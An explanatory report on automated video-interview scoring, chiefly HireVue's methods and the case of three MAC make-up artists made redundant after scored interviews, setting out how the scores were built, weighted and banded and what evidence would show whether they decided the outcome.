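# Automated video-interview scores and the people who lost jobs after them: how to judge such a decision

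## How a recorded interview can cost someone a job

In an automated video interview, a candidate records answers to fixed questions and software scores the recording. Employers mostly use these interviews to sort applicants, but some have also used them on existing employees. In the best-known case, three make-up artists in Britain lost their jobs at MAC, a brand of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, after interviews scored by software from the American company HireVue.

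Candidates usually receive a link by email. Each question appears on their phone or laptop, as text or as a clip of someone reading it out. They get a short time to prepare, often about half a minute, and then the camera records for perhaps two or three minutes. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes candidates recording their answers "with no human on the other end", so nobody can ask a follow-up or clear up a misunderstanding. The result also tends to arrive by email, and candidates may not learn from it whether a person watched the recording. *Want a job?* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Dana Anthony had a computer interview for a part-time job at the American retailer Target and learned a day later that she had not got it, but did not know why.

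Many on-screen interviews work differently. In a live video call, a human interviewer asks the questions and forms a view. Some employers have candidates record answers that a recruiter then watches and marks by hand, so there is no software score. A newer product, the AI interviewer, has spread since about 2025. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (Maurer, 2026) defines it as a conversational system that conducts a structured interview by chat, voice or video. Unlike a fixed list of recorded questions, it can respond to what the candidate has just said. News stories and surveys often call all of these "AI interviews", so it helps to find out early which kind a person had.

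### From the vendor to the decision

The vendor builds and sells the scoring software. An employer buys it and chooses the interview questions and the competencies (work-related qualities, such as problem solving) that the score should measure. Candidates record their answers, and the software gives each person a score, which may be a number, a rank or a band such as "high" or "low". The employer then decides what to do. That decision is separate from the score, and disputes about these tools are often about how closely the employer tied the decision to the score.

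*Recruitment rewired*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some employers used software to score interview transcripts for skills and competencies, and some used it to predict a candidate's personality type from the language, tone and content of their speech. The ICO saw no employer using AI on biometric data, for example to detect emotions in a video, but firms with embarrassing practices had little reason to volunteer.

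The most direct way to use a score is to set a cut score, below which the employer rejects a person or selects them for dismissal. A ranking can have the same effect. One of the ICO's examples is a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes. If its recruiters looked only at the 500 people with the highest scores, the company would reject the other 9,500 without anyone having considered them, even though it never set a cut score.

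An employer can also treat the score as one input among several. A lower weight reduces the score's influence, but even a small weight can settle a close case. Suppose an employer gives 90% of the marks to appraisals and skills and 10% to the interview. One employee gets 70 out of 100 on the first part and 40 on the interview, for a total of 67. A colleague gets 68 and 80, for a total of 69.2. If the employer has to cut one of them, the first employee loses the job despite doing better on appraisals and skills.

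An applicant may also have been rejected at a stage other than the interview. Many employers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in Britain, and filter out anyone who gives the wrong answer. Recruiters call these "kill questions". The ICO does not regard the result of this filter as a decision in the legal sense, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything about the person. A complaint about an interview score will not succeed if the applicant was rejected because of a kill question.

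### Four different outcomes

What a low score costs depends on who the person is and what the employer was choosing.

- An applicant from outside faces rejection. The applicant loses a chance at a job, and the employer usually has little to go on apart from the application and whatever tests it sets. Vendors built their tools for this situation.
- A current employee who applies for a higher post faces refusal of promotion. The employee keeps the present job. The employer knows how well the person does that job, and rather less about how they would do the next one.
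- In redundancy selection, a term from British employment law, the employer chooses which employees lose their jobs when it cuts posts. The make-up artists were in this position.
- Dismissal for some other reason, such as poor performance, has a counterpart in platform work: deactivation, where a company closes a driver's or courier's account and so ends their work. Interview scores play little part here. The automated evidence is more likely to be customer ratings, location data or an identity check, but the worker has the same trouble finding out what happened and whether a person looked at it.

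Moving a hiring tool from the first situation to the third changes the case for using it. The employers who spoke to the ICO used automated tools mainly for roles that draw many applicants and for early-career roles, where applicants may have little experience to put on a CV. In both cases, the employer lacks evidence or the time to gather it. But a shop manager choosing among six people who have worked there for years has their appraisals, sales figures and attendance records, and remembers watching them work.

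Employers can defend relying on the interview rather than past performance. Managers appraise staff differently and have favourites, and sales depend on the branch. Asking everybody the same questions in one interview at least makes it fairer to compare people from different branches. Past work is also a poorer guide to the remaining jobs if they require something the old ones did not. The less the job is changing, the weaker this defence is, and it is odd to prefer a few minutes of video to the record of someone who would go on doing the same work in the same place.

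Then there is the law. In Britain discrimination and data protection law cover applicants and employees alike, but only an employee can claim unfair dismissal, and usually only after a minimum period of service. Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022), a law firm's comment on the make-up artists' case, sets out what follows for employers: they are legally responsible for decisions about their staff even when AI generates them, and they need to be able to explain a dismissal, give the employee a right of reply and usually allow an appeal. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and will often get nothing useful. (In most of the United States employers can dismiss at will, so the gap between an applicant and an employee is narrower there.)

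A redundancy arises in British law when an employer closes a business or a workplace, or needs fewer people for a particular kind of work. The employer identifies the group of employees at risk, known as the pool, and chooses whom to dismiss using criteria such as skills, qualifications, performance and disciplinary record. Employment tribunals, which hear unfair dismissal claims, expect criteria that the employer can apply objectively and support with evidence. They also expect the employer to consult the people at risk before making a final choice, and to look for other work it could offer them. Some employers instead abolish the existing posts, create a smaller number of new ones and tell the staff to apply. Those who apply are interviewed, so software designed for recruiting new staff can be used to help decide which existing employees lose their jobs.

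### How many employers use them

The best recent British figures come from *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025), written for the Institute of Student Employers, a membership body for organisations that recruit graduates and school leavers. Of the 124 employers that answered the question on selection methods, 52% used recorded video interviews. Among those using them, 73% had only humans assess the recordings, 21% combined humans with a system, 3% used a fully automated system that followed preset rules, and 3% used a fully AI system that had learned from data. Combining these percentages suggests that about one in seven of the employers used software to judge recorded interviews at least in part, and about 3% used software alone. These estimates are rough because the two questions did not have exactly the same respondents. The survey covers only student recruitment, so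 it does not show what happens in shops, warehouses or call centres.

American figures look far higher. Fortune (2026) reported that around 63% of US job-seekers had been through an AI interview, up 13% in six months. The figure comes from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. It is also a share of candidates, whereas Lai and Hooley counted employers, and a few very large firms can interview an enormous number of people. SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% reported AI in recruiting. (SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Much of that use was reading CVs into a database, scheduling interviews or placing job adverts, none of which involves scoring an interview.

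Figures on the use of AI to assess existing staff are much less reliable. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, and also covers layoffs. But MyPerfectResume is in the CV-writing business, its survey used an online panel of 1,000 American HR employees, and "AI" in such a question can mean almost anything. SHRM found that employee relations and talent management were among the areas where AI was least used, which is consistent with the scoring of current staff still being unusual. None of these figures shows how many employers have used a video-interview score to choose people for redundancy.

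### Why employers buy them, and the objections

Employers use automated video interviews mainly because they receive so many applications. British employers received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/03, according to Lai and Hooley. The Institute of Student Employers' *Graduate jobs stabilise, but AI use disrupts recruitment* (2026) put the figure at 141 by October 2026. In the 2025 survey, 94% of employers named speed and efficiency as advantages of AI. Only a quarter thought it cheaper than paying people to do the same work, up from 10% a year before. Candidates in a recorded interview also all get the same questions, which may not happen when a busy manager interviews them live.

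Employers also told the ICO that the tools led to quicker hiring, candidates who did better in the final rounds, and new staff who stayed longer. These are the employers' own accounts of tools they had chosen. In SHRM's survey, 56% of respondents said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments had succeeded.

Critics object that candidates cannot see how the software scores them, and that it may be biased against some groups. The American privacy group EPIC, in a complaint about HireVue, called the company's method "an opaque, proprietary algorithm". Part of the complaint concerned facial analysis. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company had dropped this by January 2021. Of the employers who answered Lai and Hooley's question on the drawbacks of AI, 67% were also worried about bias. Mary Scott, a consultant who surveys students,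 says in NACE's *AI in the job search* that they have disliked pre-recorded interviews for well over a decade.

### How little is on the public record

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, which its editors compile largely from press reports. Its page on HireVue, the best-known vendor in the field, lists two incidents. Incident 95, with four reports attached, concerns the facial analysis of job applicants and includes no named individual among those harmed. Incident 192, with two reports attached, is the make-up artists' case. It involves three people and is the only one of the two incidents in which anyone lost an existing job.

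Neither the title of that entry nor its category label is a finding of fact. The title, *Three Make-Up Artists Lost Jobs Following Black-Box Automated Decision by HireVue*, attributes the decision to the vendor, but the same page lists HireVue as the system's developer and Estée Lauder as the company that deployed it. An automatic classifier filed the case under unfair discrimination, but the editors' description mentions only the lost jobs and a reported failure to explain the findings.

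The harm may be more common than the short list of cases suggests. A case reaches the catalogue only if the person learns that software scored them, objects, and gets a journalist interested, and applicants who receive a one-line rejection seldom learn about the scoring. Settlements keep other details private. The ICO could have asked employers about harm, but it studied their processes and not the outcomes. But none of this is evidence of hidden mass dismissals. Anyone judging a particular case will find few precedents and has to work from the facts of that case.

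The order of these questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. For example, nobody can tell whether a score disadvantaged older employees without first knowing which score it was and how the employer used it.

1. What happened? What was the employer choosing, who sat the interview, and what else counted towards the result?
2. How did the software make the score, and from what: the words, the voice, the face?
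3. Does the score predict how well people do this particular job?
4. Do some groups get lower scores or pass less often than others?
5. Did a person really decide, with the information, the authority and the time to reach a different result?
6. Could the person who lost out get an explanation and challenge the outcome?
7. Who is answerable for the harm: the employer, the vendor or both?
8. What did the law require the employer to do before it used the tool at all?

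## Establishing what happened: the Estée Lauder make-up artists

No tribunal ruled on the MAC case. The public accounts come from the three women, who appear in a BBC documentary as Anthea, Lizzie and Onieka, from statements by Estée Lauder and HireVue, and from journalists. These accounts mostly agree on the order of events but differ on how much the interview counted.

### From furlough to redundancy

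In 2020 the pandemic closed the shops where the women worked, and staff went on furlough, a scheme under which the British government paid most of the wages of employees who had no work. MAC then told its make-up artists that it was cutting jobs and that they would have to reapply for their own posts. City A.M.'s *Estée Lauder settles with former staff over algorithm redundancies* dates the process to 2020, "following the furlough scheme". The scheme ran until September 2021, so this presumably means after the women's own time on furlough. Cloisters' *Robin Allen KC’s AI insights on last week’s Sky News report*, a note from a barristers' chambers, also says that Anthea was furloughed, then had to reapply, and then got a low mark from the software.

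Reapplying involved an automated video interview on HireVue's platform. One question was how to create a smoky eye, according to Cosmetics Business' *Estée Lauder settles out of court with staff*. The women had to answer in words and thought it would have been easier to demonstrate. A make-up artist who does this every day at a counter may well be bad at describing it to a phone camera.

In TED Radio Hour's *How companies use AI to choose who gets hired and fired* (2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann recounts Lizzie telling her that she was not worried, because she had done a one-way interview when she first applied for the job. The programme does not name the employer, but the details match the Estée Lauder case: a British make-up artist called Lizzie, a HireVue interview, two colleagues who joined her legal action, and a settlement.

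A manager then told Lizzie that she was losing her job. In Schellmann's retelling, when Lizzie asked why, the manager answered that she had scored so low on the HireVue interview. Lizzie later found out that her score was in the lowest band, 0 to 33 points, but she never learned whether a technical fault had caused it. She appealed and lost. She told the BBC that the reply to her appeal more or less repeated a pasted sentence about algorithms, artificial intelligence and "this tiering bucket of 15,000 data points" (the "bucket" was probably the band).

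*Estée Lauder staff win payout after being ‘sacked by algorithm’* (Personnel Today, 2022) reports that none of the three had received a warning about her performance. A clean record does not show where someone ranked, because in a redundancy the employer may have to choose among people who are all doing the job properly. Onieka also said she had "exceeded expectations in everything else". If her marks on the other criteria bore that out, the interview would be the most likely reason she was selected, but nobody has published those marks.

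### The settlement

The three women began legal proceedings, and Estée Lauder settled out of court. According to Beecham's *Computer Says No on BBC Three*, the journalist Daniel Henry presented the documentary, *Computer Says No*, which aired on 16 March 2022. The women had already settled by then and could not discuss on screen what the agreement was worth.

Cosmetics Business wrote that the make-up artists had "won their legal challenge", which is an overstatement. The law firm Leigh Day explains that an employment tribunal is an independent body that hears the employee's case and the employer's defence, decides between them, and sets a remedy if the employee wins. Before bringing a claim, the employee has to notify Acas, a publicly funded conciliation service, which can try to settle the dispute without a hearing. Press reports of the MAC case do not say which legal claims the women brought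 or how far those claims had got.

The settlement establishes that there was a dispute and that Estée Lauder gave the women something to end it. It is weak evidence that the company did not think the claims were hopeless. An employer that expects to win may still pay to avoid legal costs and bad publicity, and employees with strong claims sometimes settle for little because they need the money or dread a hearing. Nobody ruled on whether the dismissals were unfair, the software was biased or the scores were wrong, and the case set no precedent.

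There is a gap in the evidence because the women's claims did not go to a full hearing, where Estée Lauder would probably have had to produce the selection criteria and the marks.

### Where the accounts conflict

Both sides accept that MAC used HireVue interviews in the redundancy process, that software assessed the interviews, and that facial analysis played some part. They disagree less on some of the remaining points than the headlines suggested.

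Anthea said she had expected a person to mark her recording afterwards. Estée Lauder said it had told all interviewees in advance that the consultation would involve a HireVue skills assessment, and had explained what role technology would play. Both accounts could be true if the briefing mentioned technology without saying plainly that software would do the marking. The text of the briefing would settle this. Anthea's assumption was a natural one. In January 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) quoted HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, as saying that only about 20% of its customers used the software's predictive scoring. The rest had people review the videos.

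Anthea also said, "Nobody saw the video, it was all algorithms." Estée Lauder denies that it was all algorithms. The company said that it used HireVue "in tandem with human decision-making" and that its teams added performance data and other feedback. People can do all of that without watching a recording, and the company's published statements don't address whether anyone watched the videos. If the company's account is right, algorithms alone may have assessed the interviews, but people were also involved in the decision.

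The company said it had given the women feedback, and the women said nobody could tell them how the software had scored them. Again, both accounts can be true, because an employer can send someone her band and a paragraph about the technology without being able to say what she did wrong.

The main dispute is over how much the interview score counted. Estée Lauder said that performance data and "other qualitative feedback" had "accounted for the majority of the employment assessment". Lizzie said a manager had given her interview score as the reason. It is also unclear whether software or staff combined the evidence. Personnel Today says the software compared the interview results with other data on the women's job performance, whereas Estée Lauder says its own teams overlaid that data on the result. If the company is right, there should be a record of people doing this.

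Much else is missing from the public record, including how many make-up artists were in the pool, how many posts MAC kept, and how the people who kept their jobs scored.

### What the 0.25% figure covers

Estée Lauder's most precise claim is that "facial recognition accounted for well under 1% (0.25%) of employees' overall assessment". Facial recognition normally means identifying someone from their face, but HireVue's software analysed expressions, which HireVue called visual analysis.

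If the figure is right, the facial result could have decided only a near tie, because the best and worst possible results differ by a quarter of a point out of 100. The Modems' *How Recruitment AI Left a Makeup Artist Jobless* reports, without citing a source, that Anthea, whose surname it gives as Mairoudhiou, did very well on performance and lost her job because the software criticised her body language. The claim about body language is hard to reconcile with a weight of 0.25%, unless she missed out very narrowly. She could still have lost the job because of her interview as a whole.

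The figure covers only the facial component. HireVue's software also assessed what people said, and Estée Lauder has not disclosed how much the interview score as a whole counted. It has said only that other evidence made up "the majority", which would be true whether the interview counted for 5% or 49% of the total. At 49%, the interview could move someone's total by up to 49 points.

Lawyers have also mistaken the facial analysis for the software's entire contribution. The law firm Irwin Mitchell asked whether Estée Lauder had handed its decision to a machine and answered "mainly no", reasoning that the AI accounted for only 1% of the decision and a human did the rest. But that 1% leaves out the software's scoring of the women's answers.

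The origin of the 0.25% figure is also in question. Fourteen months before Estée Lauder's statement, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, had used the same figure for a different measure. She told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power in most cases, but 4% in roles with a lot of customer interaction. Selling make-up at a counter is surely one of those roles.

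Predictive power measures how much the data helps a model forecast job performance, which is different from the data's weight in a score. Suppose people who smile a lot also tend to talk warmly, and the software scores both. Removing the smiles would barely harm the forecast, because the warm words carry much the same information, but smiling might still have added a fair number of points to individual scores. So a contribution of 0.25% to predictive power does not mean that facial data made up 0.25% of anyone's assessment.

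Someone probably borrowed the vendor's general figure, although Estée Lauder may have had its own calculation for the MAC interviews and the match may be a coincidence. If the figure was borrowed, 4% would have been the better one to use. Even if that was a weight within the interview score, and the interview counted for a quarter of the total, the face could have changed a make-up artist's total by only one point. The company's basic claim about the face would probably still be right, but it might not have known the number to two decimal places.

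The dates also make it unclear how visual analysis could have counted, as Estée Lauder said it had. In its statement about the film, HireVue said it had dropped the visual component "nearly two years ago", which points to the spring of 2020 or a little later. British shops closed in late March 2020, and the women did their interviews after a period on furlough, by which time HireVue had apparently stopped using visual analysis or was about to. MAC may still have been using an older version of the assessment. HireVue's *Industry leadership* says that visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other elements did "for the significant majority of jobs and industries", which leaves room for exceptions. The version number of the model that scored the women would clear this up.

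### How a minority share can decide

An interview that counts for less than half the marks can still decide who loses their job, as in the earlier example with a 10% weight. Suppose an employer has one post left for two candidates, A and B, and gives half the marks to the manager's rating, a quarter to sales and a quarter to the interview.

| Component | Weight | A | B | A's lead over B in the total |
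|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manager's rating | 50% | 74 | 72 | +1.00 |
| Sales | 25% | 72 | 70 | +0.50 |
| Interview | 25% | 40 | 65 | −6.25 |
| Total | 100% | 65.00 | 69.75 | −4.75 |

The employer keeps B, although A does better on both measures of actual work. The employer can truthfully say that 75% of the assessment came from performance. If we remove the interview and scale up the other two weights to total 100%, A scores 73.3 and B scores 71.3, so A keeps the job.

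Cutting the interview's weight changes the result only if the weight drops below about 7.4%, assuming the manager's rating and sales keep their two-to-one weighting. At that point, A's two-point lead on the work measures offsets B's 25-point lead on the interview.

The 25% is the interview's nominal weight, the share of the total marks that the employer assigned to it. A component's effective weight is its share of the differences between people's totals, which depends on how widely its scores vary. If a manager gives everybody 73, the manager's rating has no effect on who loses their job, even at a nominal weight of 50%.

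In a larger pool, an analyst can estimate effective weights from each component's standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for the manager's ratings, 4 for sales and 15 for interviews. Multiplying them by the nominal weights gives 1, 1 and 3.75. If the components are unrelated, the variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) is the sum of the squares of these numbers, 1 + 1 + 14.06, or about 16.06. Interviews account for 14.06 of that, so their effective weight is about 88%. If the components are related, a component's effective weight is its nominal weight times its covariance with the total, divided by the variance of the total.

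This could easily happen in practice. Managers are often reluctant to mark their own staff down, so their ratings bunch together, while a software score may run across most of the scale. An employer can correct for this by rescaling every component to the same spread before adding them up. But if everyone's interview score fell between 55 and 60, a 25% weight would separate any two people by at most 1.25 points, and the employer would be right to say the interview hardly mattered.

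MAC may have used a rule that nobody in the lowest band could stay, rather than a weighted total. Under such a rule, the interview would have decided the matter for Lizzie before anyone looked at her sales. The manager's reported answer fits both possibilities equally well.

### Would the outcome have changed without the score?

It is better to ask an employer whether the same people would have lost their jobs without the interview than how much the score counted. To find out, someone can repeat the selection for the whole pool with the interview and any cut score removed and the other weights scaled up. A second check is to keep the interview and work out how much higher the person would have needed to score. In the example, A needed 59 to tie with B, 19 points more than the software gave.

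The human evidence is the hard part. If managers saw the interview results before writing their ratings or "qualitative feedback", a low score might have influenced what they wrote, and taking out the interview column would not remove that influence. The fairest remedy is to use ratings from before the interview, such as the previous year's appraisals.

The employer, with some help from the vendor, should be able to produce these records:

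- the selection criteria, weights and any cut score, in a version dated before the interviews;
- every pool member's marks on every criterion, with names removed if necessary, and the number of posts the employer kept;
- the exact interview scores as well as the bands, and the version of the model that produced them;
- the recordings and transcripts, with any log of technical faults;
- logs showing who opened the recordings or the scores, and when;
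- dated copies of the managers' ratings and feedback, including any changes after the interview results came in;
- notes of the final decision and of any appeal.

An employer that kept proper notes of its redundancy exercise will already have most of this. If it cannot produce the marks for the pool, its claim that the score was a minor factor is unsupported. The employee normally has only her own result, so she cannot do the calculation.

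Even if the score caused the dismissal, the dismissal was not necessarily wrong. Employers use selection criteria to change who gets selected, and if the interview measured something the remaining jobs needed, the employer was entitled to let the score affect the decision. Whether the interview did measure that is a separate question. If the score did not cause the dismissal, the person may still have grounds to complain about how the employer handled her data or explained the decision.

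Nobody outside the dispute can do the calculation for the MAC make-up artists, though Lizzie's case comes closest. She scored at most 33 points on the interview. If it carried a quarter of the marks, a colleague who scored 60 would have gained at least 6.75 points on her, and she would have needed a clear lead elsewhere to make that up. Together with the manager's reported explanation, this makes it more likely than not that the score decided her case. But the 25% is a guess, and the explanation reached the public through Lizzie and then Schellmann. There is less evidence about Anthea and Onieka, who both described good records but have no published interview scores.

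## Finding out how the score was made

HireVue scores from different years can come from very different software. The company updates its models about once a year, according to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), so its current website may reveal little about how a 2020 interview was scored. Early systems analysed candidates' faces and voices as well as their words. HireVue later switched to software that scores only the transcript and was trained on human ratings. Some newer products give the transcript and a written marking scheme to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.

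### Faces, voices and words

*Digital Video and Game Based Assessments* (Leutner and Aichholzer, 2020) describes HireVue's early method. The software extracted more than 6,000 features (measurable details) from a recording. Many concerned language, such as the candidate's choice of words and how often they overstated or understated things. Others concerned the voice, including changes in tone and the gaps between words. For the face, the software used the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible movements such as raising the brow or wrinkling the nose, to produce over 250 variables.

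A statistical model then combined the features into a prediction. Leutner and Aichholzer give figures for only one model. Using the language features alone, its predictions had a correlation of 0.5632 with the outcome it was meant to predict. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Adding the voice and face features raised this to 0.5644, an improvement of about 0.2%.

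EPIC's *In re HireVue* reports a much higher figure from HireVue, which had said that facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Both figures can be right, because a factor's weight in a score is different from its predictive power. The worst combination for a candidate would be a heavy weight with little predictive power, because they could lose points for an expression that gave the employer almost no new information.

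Part of the difficulty is deciding what a face is supposed to show. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) built their own system from 1,073 mock interviews. It measured 19 facial movements, head position, voice and words. They trained some models to predict how interviewers judged each person's personality, and others to predict how people described themselves. The models trained on interviewers' judgements did better, although the evidence for their reliability was mixed. There was little evidence that the models trained on self-descriptions were reliable or valid.

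This suggests that such systems are better at learning what impression someone makes on camera than what the person is like. It doesn't prove that the software was wrong about them, because people do not always describe themselves accurately. Leutner and Aichholzer raise a similar concern about the research they cite in favour of non-verbal cues. Most of it relied on observers' ratings of personality, and observers may react to age, attractiveness or gender.

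Reading emotions from faces is harder still. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that people express the same emotion differently depending on their culture, the situation and the individual, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. Someone who frowns during a recorded interview may be irritated, thinking or squinting at the screen. Even a correct reading may be irrelevant, since a person reapplying for her own job has good reason to be anxious.

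HireVue's published method could work without naming emotions, because a model can link a facial movement directly to an outcome. But someone still has to explain why a wrinkled nose should raise or lower a make-up artist's score.

Some researchers still use faces in scoring. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses video, sound and text on a public collection of 2,011 recorded answers. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, which means its ranking of the answers was moderately similar to the human raters'. The correlation fell to 0.49 without the video, 0.46 without the sound and 0.44 without the text. So faces helped the system match human ratings, more than they did in HireVue's model. But people who rate videos probably react to faces, so software that can see the faces will predict their ratings better even if faces have nothing to do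 with the job.

### When HireVue dropped facial analysis

HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. It said it had made the decision "earlier this year", which is unlikely to mean the first eleven days of January, so HireVue probably wrote the text in 2020. A HireVue press release carried by Modern Hire dates the removal to early 2020. Most likely, HireVue made the change then and did not tell the public until January 2021.

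Because the change covered only new assessments, the date of an interview does not settle whether the software analysed the person's face.

HireVue said that software had become so much better at analysing language that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. The company was also under public pressure. EPIC (2021) points out that it had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, a year before the announcement. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, HireVue's chief executive acknowledged the public outcry. Both explanations can be true, because even a little bad publicity is a good reason to drop facial analysis if it adds about 0.001 to a correlation.

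The announcement covered visual analysis and did not mention dropping voice analysis. By October 2021, *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021) described a system that scored interviews from transcripts. Whether earlier interviews were also scored on voice is a separate question worth asking. HireVue now says in its *AI Readiness Guide* that none of its products analyses facial expressions or emotions and that its scored interviews ignore tone of voice. Its newer AI Interviewer does assess fluency and pronunciation, but as part of a test of spoken English.

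### Teaching software to mark like a person

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of text-only scoring. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The team built 15 models, one for each competency, such as adaptability or problem solving.

Psychologists first wrote a five-level rating scale for each competency, from "novice" to "expert", with descriptions of the behaviour that belongs at the bottom, middle and top. HireVue then hired 30 people with little experience of rating interviews and trained them. The trainees had an introductory session of up to two hours, then a session of an hour or more on each competency, in which they practised on about five real answers and discussed their marks.

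The raters watched recordings of real applicants in the United States, mostly for entry-level jobs. At least two people, and usually three, rated each answer, and the software was trained to predict the average of their ratings. A typical competency had about seven questions and 317 answers to each, or roughly 2,400 answers in all.

Next, Rev AI's speech recognition software turned the recordings into text, and HireVue turned the text into numbers in two ways. The first marked each word on a long list with a 1 if it appeared in the answer and a 0 if it did not. The second used RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook that represents a passage as 768 numbers, none of which has a simple meaning such as friendliness. RoBERTa takes context into account, so "green" gets different numbers in "green car" than in "green initiative". HireVue had first trained it further on interview transcripts to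 adapt it to how people talk in interviews.

The word list helps explain the "15,000 data points" that Lizzie, one of the MAC make-up artists, read about in the reply to her appeal. An answer in the study lasted about a minute and three-quarters, which is perhaps 250 words. If a system checks for thousands of words, nearly all of those data points are zeros. A high count sounds thorough, but it does not show that the software knows much about the person. (MAC's version may have counted other things as well.)

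### The formula

The last step is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

predicted rating = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is a feature, such as whether a certain word appears, and each w is its weight. During training, the software looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ w² + β × (gap between groups)²

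The first part adds up the prediction error over all the answers in the training data. The second part, controlled by λ (lambda), penalises large weights. Without it, the software would learn from coincidences. If only two applicants said "Tuesday" and both happened to get high ratings, "Tuesday" could get a large weight. The third part, controlled by β (beta), penalises differences between the average predicted ratings of groups such as men and women. Liff and colleagues describe this penalty in words and refer to earlier work for the details, so the squared gap here is a simplified version.

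Suppose eight answers, four from group A and four from group B, have an average rating of 3 overall. The software looks for only two words. "Resolved" appears in two answers from each group. "Liaised" appears in three of group A's answers and one of group B's. For each word, the answers that contain it have an average rating one point higher than the answers that don't. The two words occur independently of each other.

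With no penalties, each word gets a weight of 1. Setting λ to 0.5 reduces both weights to 0.8. Setting β to 6 as well leaves "resolved" at 0.8 but cuts "liaised" to 0.5, because only "liaised" contributes to the gap between the groups.

| Words in the answer | No penalties | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| "Resolved" only | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| "Liaised" only | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
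| Neither | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.35 |
| Gap between group averages | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The group penalty changes how people rank. Someone who said only "resolved" now scores higher than someone who said only "liaised", although the raters valued the words equally. This improves the score if "liaised" is just a word that group A uses more, but makes it less accurate if people who say it are better at the job. Nothing in the formula shows which is true. A larger β narrows the gap between the groups further but makes the predictions match the raters' scores less closely. Two psychologists weighed this trade-off when they chose the final setting.

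HireVue's earlier method was cruder because it deleted features, whereas a penalty can reduce a feature's weight without removing it. Leutner, Liff and colleagues give the example of a model with 13,335 features. One feature, words about thinking and knowing, contributed 0.19% of the model's performance but 7% of the difference between men and women, so HireVue deleted it.

To apply the penalty, HireVue needed to know which group each applicant belonged to, but it had no self-reported information for the training interviews. It therefore used other software to guess each applicant's gender, race and age bracket from still images of the video. An earlier study had put the accuracy of these guesses at between 87% and 99%. Software thus analyzed faces to make the scores fairer, although the face played no part in the scores themselves. The penalty covers only gender, race and age, so it does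 nothing directly for a disabled candidate, for example. Testing is needed to show whether it works for the groups it does cover.

### A prediction of a rating

The finished model predicts the rating that trained people would give an answer, not how well the candidate will do the job, because its training data included nobody's job performance. Finding out whether people with high ratings also do good work requires separate evidence.

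HireVue has described how its scores are made in different ways. In its 2021 announcement, it said the goal of its models was to relate an interview to how the applicant would perform in a specific role. A HireVue help page says the software compares candidates with "top performers for the same position", then explains that its developers trained it on ratings by behavioural analysts. The 2025 statement is clearer and describes models that "mimic trained expert human rater judgements".

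Leutner, Liff and colleagues report that HireVue also built custom models for particular employers, which predicted outcomes such as sales or whether staff stayed for a year. In one model for flight attendants, the outcome was who got hired. The choice of outcome matters as much as the method, because a model trained on the airline's hiring decisions gives higher scores to the kind of people the airline already preferred.

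In the 2024 study, the models' predictions correlated 0.66 on average with the human ratings, and HireVue now reports 0.69 across 19 competencies. Squaring these figures shows that the models account for a little under half of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is noise, because the human raters did not fully agree with one another. But an individual's score can easily differ from what a panel of raters would have given her.

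HireVue goes too far when it says its scores come close to those of expert interviewers "but without the unconscious biases". A model is more consistent than a tired interviewer, and the group penalty limits some average differences. But Liff and colleagues themselves warn that errors in the ratings will show up in the model. Their raters also watched the videos, while the model is given only text. If the raters tended to favour people who looked confident, and those people used certain words, the model could learn to give higher scores for those words.

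The competency scores also overlap more than they appear to. The software's communication score had an average correlation of 0.74 with its scores for other competencies, higher than its correlation with the human ratings of communication. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since people who express themselves badly give raters less to go on. But it means an employee with a low score for adaptability, for example, may simply have given a short or muddled answer.

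The model that scored the make-up artists may also have been trained on different kinds of questions from the ones they answered. HireVue trained the models in the 2024 study on answers to questions about past behaviour or hypothetical situations, such as a time when the applicant had to adapt to a big change. MAC asked how to create a smoky eye. Hickman and colleagues note that some vendors let employers use questions that differ from the ones in the training data. A model trained without any answers to technical questions about make-up can still produce a score for one, but that score may not mean the same as a score for the kind of question it was trained on. The training data for MAC's model is unknown.

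### From a rating to a band

Candidates and managers rarely see the predicted rating itself. HireVue (2025) says that employers see candidates in tiers and in rank order. It recommends that they turn the tiers on and the numerical scores off. An example in HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2022) puts scores of 67 to 100 in the top tier, 36 to 66 in the middle and 0 to 33 at the bottom. (The example has no tier for 34 or 35, which is probably a slip, but anyone with such a score should ask what happened to it.)

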